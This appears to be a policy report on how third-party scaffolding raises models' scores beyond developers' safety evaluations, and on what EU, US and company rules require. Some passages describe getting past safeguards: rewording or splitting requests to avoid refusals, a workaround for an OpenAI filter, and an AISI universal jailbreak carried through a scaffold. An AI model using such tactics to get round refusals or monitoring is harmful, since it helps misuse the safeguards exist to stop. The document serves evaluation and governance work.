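Someone who can recognise success can keep trying until they get it. If each attempt costs *c* dollars and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is *c*/*p*. At $40 per attempt and a 5% chance of success, that is $800. A score that seems safely low to a developer may therefore offer little protection against someone who needs only one success and can pay for repeated attempts. However, the independence assumption understates the attacker's cost, since a model fails some tasks on every attempt.

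Building a scaffold usually takes far more time and money than using one. The co-founder of Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for developing AI software, spent about two months building an agent for o1 and ran 977 evaluations. One full run of Land's system on the public puzzles cost about $2,400, and Land did not test most components separately because that would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who copies a finished scaffold does not have to repeat this work. Land released the full source code and more than 7 million lines of records from the public run, so the next user needs only an account and enough money for tokens.

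### Models that build scaffolds

Building a scaffold takes less skill than it used to, because models can now do much of the work. Land used AI tools to write the code and think through the design, and thinks this is why one person could build such a complicated system. Models are unlikely to refuse such requests, because writing a planner or a memory for a coding agent is ordinary software work, whatever the agent will do later.

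Some of this work needs hardly any human involvement. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues that reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, an automated process revised the scaffold using records of earlier runs. The score is not remarkable now, but no person had to design the tools and memory that produced it. Barbaste and colleagues add that the finished scaffold also worked with models from other families. An outsider could therefore run such a process on an existing model, then use the resulting scaffold with a new model soon after its release.

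In the August 2026 experiment in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, each builder model worked inside a commercial product (Cursor, Claude Code or Codex) and wrote a scaffold for a weaker model. The builder could check its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers, and the researchers then tested the scaffold on 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Every combination of builder and product produced a net gain, and builders did better with more reasoning effort. The choice of builder model mattered much more than the choice of product.

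This evidence is a limited guide to dangerous capabilities in two ways. The questions all tested reasoning about what other people believe or want, and the best scaffolds answered one of the four sets almost mechanically by applying rules. A real attack or a laboratory procedure offers fewer such shortcuts. The builders could also check their scaffolds against known answers. An attacker building a scaffold for computer intrusion can similarly practise on test machines, where it is obvious whether the break-in worked. Nobody can get such quick and safe feedback on a biological weapon, so automated scaffold building should help less there.

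When a developer makes a rule-out claim, the model in question is often the best one available, so third parties have no stronger model to build its scaffold. But the builders in *AI4AI at Test-Time* included GPT-5.4-mini itself, so a model can apparently improve its own results by writing its own scaffolding code. It is still unclear how much this adds for a leading model on long tasks.

### What holds outsiders back

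Developers can make a stronger scaffold less useful by controlling access to the model, even if they don't control the scaffold. In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a few customers first and adds others over weeks or months. This gives the developer time to see what skilled users can do with the model before people who would misuse it get access. The delay offers protection only if the developer uses it to learn this, because everyone else can spend the same time preparing.

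Vetted access separates users for longer. The developer checks who customers are and what they want to do, then gives approved customers a version with fewer restrictions. The public gets a version that refuses the most dangerous requests. If the checks work, the public can run its best scaffold only on the restricted version, so the score for that combination is the one that matters for misuse by the public. Stolen accounts and dishonest employees could still expose the less restricted version to misuse, and approved customers such as security firms are among the people most able to build strong scaffolds.

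Refusals can affect an elaborate scaffold more than a simple one, because the elaborate one gives the model more chances to refuse. If a model refuses each request in a dangerous task 2% of the time and one refusal ends the attempt, a scaffold that makes 30 requests would avoid a refusal only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). But a good scaffold can retry or reword a request, and one that splits the task into small pieces may send requests that each look harmless.

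Filters can interfere even with harmless work. The engineer at Weights & Biases found that o1 sometimes lost track of the order of events, reporting that a test still failed when it had not rerun the test since its last edit. Telling o1 to review every earlier step in order might have fixed this, but prompts of that kind more often triggered an OpenAI filter for invalid prompts. The engineer solved the problem with a feature that automatically reran chosen commands after every edit. The filter delayed the engineer somewhat but did not keep the agent from getting a high score.

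Through monitoring, a provider can review everything an account does over days or weeks and close the account if it finds misuse. A scaffold that makes hundreds of requests leaves a long record, but misuse is hard to identify because an honest company's coding agent produces similar traffic. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had found attackers using ordinary agent tools, which suggests that monitoring can catch such use and that attackers don't need exotic software.

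Besides hiding private reasoning, providers limit the number of requests outsiders can make and switch off features in some modes. In Land's public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and the rest failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. The system still finished because it kept retrying, but Land believes failed requests like these inflated the cost of the official run.

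Such limits can affect the tester more than the public. ARC Prize officially tested Land's system in a mode in which OpenAI keeps no record of requests. That mode disabled tool calls, so the model could not run its code and correct it step by step, as it had in Land's own run. The system scored 72.9% in the official test and 76.1% in Land's run. The missing tools explain at most part of the difference, because the puzzles were different and OpenAI's service was unstable at the time. Still, an ordinary customer could use a stronger version of the scaffold than the one ARC Prize tested.

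### When outsiders beat published hacking scores

In April 2024, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* tested how well models could find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta concluded that models were still far from doing well and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their current state. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, obtained far higher scores from one of the same models.

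In Meta's test, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would make the program fail. It could not reason first or try anything out. Google's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The scaffold also checked each proposed solution automatically and allowed up to 20 separate attempts.

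On the buffer overflow tests, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 0.71 with one Naptime attempt and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since Glazunov and Brand got only 0.20 from 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. Most of it came from the tools and the room to reason. Naptime did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 in 20 attempts without it and 0.21 with it.

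The gain on the harder memory corruption tests was smaller than Google's headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76, although Meta had scored GPT-4 Turbo itself at 0.16, not 0.24. Some of the test programs had an easy, unintended flaw. When Glazunov and Brand removed it and gave both setups the same improved crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in one attempt with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. With 20 attempts the scores were 0.32 and 0.55, so Naptime helped mainly when the model had repeated attempts.

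Naptime is a published design made from standard parts (a debugger, a Python interpreter and a code browser). A competent security engineer could probably have built something similar, although Project Zero's team had been developing its version since mid-2023. Adding a sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability required no engineering, and it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's buffer overflow score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. No capability threshold depended on Meta's result, but Meta had drawn a general conclusion about what current models could do from a test that did not allow ordinary ways of working. Glazunov and Brand thought that the models needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers.

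Hacking exercises for students show a similar pattern. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding something. They compare this with the 24 of 81 tasks (29%) that Google DeepMind had reported earlier that year. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while the Palisade team used GPT-4o with o1-preview as the planner, so the 66-point difference by itself is weak evidence about the effect of scaffolding.

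The study also contains a fairer comparison. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4o took up to 10 actions per attempt, saw only its last five actions, and got at most 500 characters of each result. It solved 43 tasks in ten attempts. Turtayev and colleagues then gave it the full history, longer results, more hacking tools, 30 actions and a prompt to reason before each action. With GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 tasks in five attempts. The same model thus solved 36 more tasks, a gain of 42 percentage points, in half as many attempts, though each attempt was longer.

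No single addition was essential. Removing either the planning step or the extra software packages reduced the number of tasks solved by only three. Among changes to the scaffold, the largest drop was eight tasks, from switching off a feature that made the model write its commands in a fixed format. The result is therefore easier to reproduce, because a person who gets one or two details wrong will still do well.

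Some of the answers may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those were easy enough to solve in a step or two. Memorised answers could help explain why OpenAI's models beat Gemini. They are less likely to explain GPT-4o's improvement, because its training data was the same in both scaffolds.

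Almost anyone with programming experience could have used this scaffold, because the code was public, the tools were standard, and OpenAI sold access to the models. However, the exercises are at high-school level, and no capability threshold depended on them. Even so, the finding gives developers a reason not to be reassured by a low score on hacking exercises.

### Outside scores for o1 and on ARC-AGI-2

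The case of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in late 2024, comes closer to involving a real threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's safety policy. SWE-bench Verified was one of the tests for it, so an outside score well above OpenAI's would have been evidence about a capability threshold.

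OpenAI had claimed nearly 49% for o1, according to The Decoder, but Weights & Biases soon reported 64.6%. Its agent had custom editing tools and used GPT-4o to compress the history of its work. It made five separate attempts at each task, then used o1 to help choose the best one.

OpenAI's choice of scaffold probably explains part of the gap. It used Agentless, which takes the model through fixed stages of finding a fault, repairing it and checking the repair. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says OpenAI chose Agentless because it was the best open-source scaffold when the test was first set up, and because the earlier o1-preview was not trained to run code or edit files. OpenAI trained o1 to use tools, especially to write and run code, but kept the older model's scaffold. It also used no special strategy for choosing among finished solutions. The outside agent both used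 tools and selected among finished solutions, so the 16-point difference comes from the tools and the extra computation together.

A person who downloaded a popular agent would have scored well below OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got only about 30% when he ran o1 in OpenHands, which gives a model much more freedom than Agentless. A custom scaffold scored well above OpenAI's result with the same model, but it took an expert two months to build, and its framework was not yet public when the score appeared. In early 2025, this scaffold was available only to its maker and to people able to do similar work. The company that made it also had a commercial interest in the result, because the agent advertised its products.

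OpenAI's safety tests and the outside agent may not have used the same version of o1. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the system card's data did not come from the model OpenAI released. He also thought that o1 scored unreasonably poorly on many of the dangerous-capability tests, and that OpenAI had not drawn out what it could do. If he is right about the version, part of any gap between the system card's results and an outside score comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

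Even a clean score of 64.6% would not have shown that o1 had reached the Medium level, because repairing reported bugs is only one part of working autonomously. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warns that the benchmark's tasks have increasingly appeared in models' training data. That casts doubt on high scores in general, though less on a difference between two scaffolds running the same model. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI's published score understated what a determined expert could get from o1 on this kind of task, by an amount that should have interested anyone judging the model's autonomy.

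The best-verified outside result, Land's 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, has no connection to a threshold. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize ran the official test itself on unpublished puzzles, so Land could not have fitted the system to them. When ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026, the next two systems on its list were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at 54.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold from an outside company, Poetiq, at 54.0%. Poetiq's system beat Google's own best entry by about 9 points at less than half the cost per puzzle.

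Land combined three models, so the result is hard to compare with any one developer's claim. The closest comparison is GPT-5.2's own score of 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, because GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidate answers and did all the judging. The scaffold added 20 points at about 20 times the cost.

Much of this came from Land's simple idea of having the models attack each puzzle as text, as a picture and as a programming problem, because a rule that is hard to see in one form may be obvious in another. In the public run, at least one candidate answer was correct for 144 of 167 test grids. The judging stage solved 128, and a plain majority vote over the same candidates would have solved about 120. Someone could therefore have had most of the benefit by trying several forms and taking a vote, without the more delicate judging stage.

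Land reports that models released after the system's submission in December 2025 soon narrowed its lead on their own, at a fraction of the cost. An outside scaffold can be the best available for only a short period, but for a dangerous capability that period could begin on the day of release, when the developer's safeguards depend on its own test.

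## What do laws and company policies require an evaluation to match?

The European Union has the most specific rules about scaffolding. They call for state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match what misusers could get out of a model and how people are likely to use it. California's law mainly requires developers to publish their own methods. Company policies vary, and Anthropic's current policy promises less about elicitation than the one it followed in 2025.

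### Who has to follow the EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Its July 2025 chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU. Companies that sign the Code commit to its measures, and others must comply with the Act in some other way. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign.

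The Code has no penalties of its own, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The Commission's AI Office receives the developers' risk reports and assesses whether they comply.

Under the Code, signatories must define measurable capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, at least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. Every signatory therefore has to make a rule-out claim, and Appendix 3.2 of the Code governs the tests that support it.

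### Matching attackers

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", for example by adapting computing effort, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and by fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It also sets two minimum duties, one about attackers and one about ordinary use.

The tests have to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the developer's risk scenarios. This requirement depends on what those actors are able to do, so a weak scaffold isn't acceptable just because the developer has never caught an attacker using a better one. If a criminal group could build a scaffold with a planner and a checker in two weeks, the developer has to test the model with a scaffold that is as capable.

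The Code doesn't define a misuse actor or give a budget for one. The developer writes the scenarios and decides how many to write, so a company that considers only lone beginners sets itself an easier test than one that also considers organised criminals. However, scenarios about beginners alone would be hard to defend, because the Code's description of cyber risk covers both helping newcomers and increasing the damage an attack can do.

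The Code requires every signatory to protect its model's weights against theft by outsiders roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. These figures don't apply to elicitation, but a developer that guards its weights against such a group would struggle to argue that the group is irrelevant to misuse. A budget of $1 million would pay for 25,000 attempts at $40 each, the maximum cost estimated earlier. The group would also have far more labour than Land, who worked alone.

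Appendix 3.2 also doesn't say which point in time an evaluation must match. A model may stay on sale for a year, during which attackers' scaffolds will improve. The Code addresses this with a safety margin that must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be.

### Matching ordinary use

The other minimum duty is to match the "expected use context", for example by using equivalent scaffolding or tools. Developers must consider products that they or others plan to build on the model. They must also consider integrations "currently used for similar models" if they know of them and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model.

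- **"Similar models"** are those that the developer assumes to have materially similar capabilities, going by the information it has. They need not be its own, so a popular agent built on a competitor's model can count. This makes sense, since Barbaste and colleagues found that successful features soon spread from one coding agent to another.
- **Knowledge** of the integration is necessary, so a developer does not have to match a private scaffold it has never heard of. This might seem to reward ignorance, but other measures require developers to gather information before testing and to monitor use after release. No developer could plausibly claim ignorance of a free, widely used coding agent.
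- **"Cannot exclude"** depends on how the developer sells the model. A company that offers a model to anyone with a credit card can exclude very little. One that serves only a few vetted customers may be able to rule out some uses by contract.
- **"Equivalent"** scaffolding presumably need not be identical, and scores are a better guide to equivalence than lists of parts. On Liu and Han's bug-repair tasks, mini-SWE-agent could pass as equivalent to Claude Code despite being far simpler. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that discards the model's reasoning could not pass as equivalent to one that keeps it.

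It is less clear whether the duty covers a scaffold that one researcher posted online. The wording refers to integrations into AI systems that people use, which suggests products more than experiments. An experimental scaffold may still matter for the duty about attackers, because a skilled attacker could copy it.

### What "state of the art" means

The Code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers of such models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce risk. A developer therefore can't justify evaluating a model with a plain loop by showing that its competitors do the same.

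By this definition, the test should normally include methods that researchers have published and shown to work, such as compaction on long tasks. But the Code doesn't specify how soon after publication a method counts, whether an unpublished method can belong to the forefront, or whether cost matters. For example, Land's system led the ARC-AGI-2 list at about 20 times the cost of GPT-5.2 alone, and it is unclear whether a developer would have to spend that much to match it.

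Two other passages make the standard less absolute. Signatories may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. For example, if the threshold is solving 50% of tasks, a model that solves 38% needs to be tested with an elaborate scaffold, but one that solves 2% probably doesn't. The glossary also describes elicitation as measuring the capabilities "that can likely be attained", which is a lower bar than the highest score any conceivable scaffold could produce.

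### The time and money a test needs

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. They should also have engineers to find refusals and software bugs, like the one in Starace's study, that might artificially lower the scores.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results. Four weeks is enough to run a model in several existing scaffolds, but probably not to build a scaffold as good as a determined outsider's, so developers would benefit from preparing scaffolds on earlier models, as Land did.

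Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators unless they looked for evaluators early and failed to appoint any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception depends partly on whether the model scores no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks.

### When new scaffolding requires an update

After release, Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to monitor the model's capabilities and use. It suggests methods such as checking public leaderboards, collecting user feedback, and watching software repositories and forums. A stronger third-party scaffold would probably appear first in these sources. The signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

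Measure 7.6 requires an update to the risk report when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Scaffolding isn't on the list of examples by name, but several of them would cover it:

- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through extra tools or more computing at the time of use
- people have begun to use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
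- new developments suggest that the original tests do not carry over to real use, or that the assessment was materially inaccurate

The word "materially" excludes small gains. If a model scores 38% and the threshold is 50%, a new scaffold that raises the score to 40% would probably not require an update, but one that raises it to 53% almost certainly would. A rise to 45% is harder to judge, because the score would stay below the threshold but might use up the safety margin. The report has to list foreseeable conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so a developer can reduce this uncertainty in advance by specifying, for example, that a score above 45% with a public scaffold would reopen the question.

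To update a report, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still valid. The Code requires it to do this within a "reasonable" time after it becomes aware of the problem. The deadline is stricter when the developer causes the change. For example, if it gives the model a powerful new tool that undermines the original case, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the tool. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the models' capabilities have not changed or another exception applies.

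A weak test of one model can affect other models that were judged safe by comparison with it. If a stronger scaffold shows that this reference model was riskier than its developer thought, it may no longer count as safe. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for any model that relied on the comparison, or to assess that model in full.

### What company policies promise

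According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company originally set numerical requirements for its tests, including a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, it replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods could go out of date.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to showing that researchers with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers could not get dangerous results from the model. The company promised to test the model without safety training and to consider how much attackers might gain from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". It also had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".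 "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

A critic could have used that definition, because a published planner-and-checker scaffold that anyone can run from a laptop clearly meets it. A scaffold that needs OpenAI's internal tools does not. Version 2.2, which was in force when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, also treated six months of improvements in elicitation, including better scaffolding, as a reason to test a model thoroughly again. If Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

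Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. That version doesn't mention scaffolding, and it mentions elicitation only in the change log. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy doesn't specifically require a new test when outsiders build a better scaffold for an existing model.

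The newer policy may still lead to good testing. A requirement for convincing arguments can adapt to new methods better than a fixed list, and Anthropic will show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who can object. But the policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research. If weak elicitation leads the company to place a model below that threshold, the review is not mandatory, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request one.

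METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI and NVIDIA have safety policies but are not among the seven. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, listed the versions in force in November 2025 as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1.

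This count covers only whether a policy addresses the subject, so we can't use it to identify which company sets the highest standard. Anthropic is probably on the list because of an earlier version of its policy, since version 3.4 contains no elicitation commitment. A company that wants to meet the EU standard could copy it into its own framework. METR (2025) outlines such a framework, with requirements for state-of-the-art elicitation and suitable safety margins.

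### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is much looser than the EU's duty to match attackers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) says it requires large developers to publish details of how they try to prevent risks to public safety. Anthropic, which supported the law, says developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks but have flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

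New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, traces both state laws and the EU's rules to the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves.

When a law relies on a company's own framework, a critic has to check the document that the law covers. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A researcher who thinks Anthropic broke a legal promise about its testing should therefore start with the compliance framework. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a breach will be hard to prove even when a better scaffold was available.

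### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators is not binding, but it explains clearly which scaffold suits each kind of claim an evaluator might want to make.

To find out whether a model has a capability, or to rule one out, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools, scaffolding and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run every model in the same scaffold or small set of scaffolds. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack for the relevant type of adversary.

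The third kind of test can need its own scaffold. AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got harmful cyber content in response to every malicious request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted the pattern and kept it in place over a long exchange. A tester who typed requests one at a time could easily have underestimated how serious the weakness was.

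The "capable user" in the first test is more skilled than a beginner, and "reasonably" excludes extreme effort, but OpenAI doesn't set a limit in hours or dollars. A professional might reasonably spend a week adapting an open-source agent for an important task, while the two months that the Weights & Biases engineer spent on an agent for o1 seem more like a research project. But a serious attacker might consider two months worthwhile, so the standard may be too low for misuse unless evaluators count such attackers as capable users.

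OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, because customers are likely to use its models that way. METR's comparison with Triframe suggests that a tester who used only Codex could still miss some of a model's capabilities.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check an evaluation against any of these standards only if they know how the developer ran it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for one model each.

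| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scaffolding, tools, flexible token limits, revised prompts, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Scaffolding, tools, repeated attempts, helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolding, tools, repeated attempts, varied prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None |
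| DeepSeek, R1 | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None |

The five developers that reported nothing may still have done some elicitation, but outsiders could not judge it. The lack of disclosure is most worrying for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because their weights are public.

Even the better reports had gaps. Google DeepMind gave useful details, such as the number of attempts per task in its cybersecurity tests (10 to 50). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentioned scaffolding, prompting and custom training "where relevant" but did not specify which tests used them, so a reader couldn't tell whether a low score on a given test came from a strong scaffold or a plain one.

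The comparison covers models from 2025, so it doesn't show what the same companies disclose now. OpenAI, for one, now recommends disclosing more than its GPT-5 card did. It says reports should state the scaffold, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts, tokens used and, where possible, the expected cost of one success.

The EU's rules require more detail, but most of it goes only to the AI Office. A signatory's report must describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know that a developer used a weak scaffold when outside researchers can't confirm it.

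### Three standards and the invented case

These rules contain three different standards. An attacker standard is based on what relevant misuse actors could achieve with the model, an expected-use standard on the products and tools customers will probably use, and a best-available standard on the strongest known methods, whoever uses them.

In the invented case, the developer reported 38% from a plain loop, below the 50% threshold, and a researcher later reached 53% with a planner and a checker. Suppose also that a commercial coding agent was already on sale when the developer ran its test, and that the model scores 44% in it. The researcher's design was also public, but no product used it, and she needed two weeks to rebuild it. A trading firm has a private scaffold that gets 57% and that nobody outside the firm knows about.

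| Standard | Scaffold the test should have matched | Score | Still below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, if the threat is a lone beginner | Commercial agent | 44% | Yes |
| Attacker, if the threat is a criminal group with programmers | Planner and checker | 53% | No |
| Expected use | Commercial agent | 44% | Yes |
| Best available | Planner and checker | 53% | No |

The developer's test falls short of every standard in the table, because even a beginner could have bought a better scaffold than the plain loop. However, its conclusion fails under only some of the standards. Under the attacker standard, the result depends entirely on which attacker the developer had to consider, which is determined by a scenario the developer wrote. The expected-use result would also change if companies were already selling products with planners and checkers for similar models, since the developer would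 then have to match those products.

No standard clearly includes the trading firm's 57%. The developer could not have tested with a scaffold it didn't know existed, and outsiders couldn't get it either. A safety margin is the only protection against such a scaffold, and the invented policy doesn't have one. If the policy required a 10-point margin, even the commercial agent's 44% would be too close to the threshold.

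A signatory to the EU Code has to meet all three standards, so the deciding score would be 53%, the highest they call for. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would probably lead to the same result, because a moderately resourced group could rebuild a public design in two weeks without special infrastructure. The wording of version 3.4 would not settle the dispute, so the researcher would have to argue that 38% was poor evidence for the conclusion in Anthropic's risk report.

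## When does stronger outside scaffolding make an evaluation inadequate?

Stronger outside scaffolding makes an evaluation inadequate when the developer used the test to rule out a dangerous ability, the scaffold could plausibly raise the score to the threshold, and the developer knew of the scaffold or should have expected it. If the model was far below the threshold, even a poor test can support the right conclusion. A scaffold that appeared later and that nobody could have expected gives the developer a reason to test again, but it does not make the original evaluation inadequate.

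### From a better scaffold to an inadequate test

Critics can easily jump from "outsiders have a better scaffold" to "the evaluation was inadequate". The full argument has more steps:

1. The developer tested the model with its own scaffold, and the model scored below the threshold.
2. Third parties can get a scaffold in which the same model scores higher on the same kind of task.
3. The test therefore understated what third parties can do with the model.
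4. With the better scaffold, the model might reach the threshold.
5. The test therefore does not support the claim that the model is below the threshold.

Showing that an outside scaffold is stronger can be hard, because outsiders often don't know what the developer used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. All three were weak on listing the conditions under which testers had elicited the model's abilities. A critic may therefore be comparing a known scaffold with a guess at the developer's, although a developer that withheld the details has little basis for objecting to this.

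A genuinely higher score on the same version of the model shows that the test understated what outsiders can do, but whether the model might reach the threshold depends on the size of the gain and how far the score still is from the threshold.

A rule-out claim also depends on more than elicitation. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind such claims about an existing model: the developer has considered every relevant way of causing harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task, and the testers drew out the model's full ability. A better scaffold casts doubt only on the third.

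### Rule-out claims and comparisons

A rule-out claim is about the highest score the relevant people could get, so a single higher score can refute it. That score need not change which of two models does better under the same conditions. Suppose the developer in the invented case also ran its previous model in the plain loop and got 30%, compared with 38% for the new one. A scaffold that adds 15 points to both gives 45% and 53%. The comparison holds because the new model is still 8 points better, but its score is now above the 50% threshold.

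This is why the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, can reasonably run every model in the same plain command-line scaffold in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A higher score from one of those models in Claude Code does not show a mistake in the ranking.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which results carry over to a new scaffold. Suppose a model that scored *x* in the old scaffolds scores *αx* + *β* + *ε* in a new one, where *α* and *β* are the same for every model and *ε* is specific to this one. The order of the models stays roughly the same if *α* is positive and the *ε* terms are small. The scores, which a rule-out claim depends on, stay roughly the same only if *α* is also close to 1 and *β* close to 0. In practice, the order roughly held when the scaffold changed, even when the scores did not.

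*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic's figures may well rank the two models correctly, but they are poor evidence of the best performance a skilled outsider could get from either.

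Testing models under equal conditions doesn't always produce a reliable ranking. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. The benchmark was tiny, and rerunning one unchanged setup moved its score by 13 points, so chance could explain the changes in ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which separated the effects of models, scaffolds and benchmarks, also found that rankings of models alone are less reliable than leaderboards suggest.

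A weak scaffold can also hide a real difference between models. Glazunov and Brand ran corrected memory corruption tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. With Meta's prompt and the better crash detector, both models scored 0.32 in 20 attempts. In Google's Naptime scaffold, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55. Meta's setup hid this gap because it gave neither model any tools.

Stronger outside scaffolding can make an evaluation inadequate when the developer compares the new model with an older one to support a claim that the new one is below a capability threshold, as Anthropic partly did for Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can refute such a claim with a scaffold that helps the new model much more than the old one.

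### How far below the threshold was the score?

In the invented case, the developer reported 38%, 12 points below the 50% threshold. Three measured gains give an idea of what scaffolding might add. Starace reports gains of 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions, and Epoch AI reports 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The table applies these gains to the reported 38% and to a model that scored only 15%.

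| Gain from better scaffolding | Reported 38% becomes | Reported 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 44% | 21% |
| 15 points | 53% | 30% |
| 28 points | 66% | 43% |

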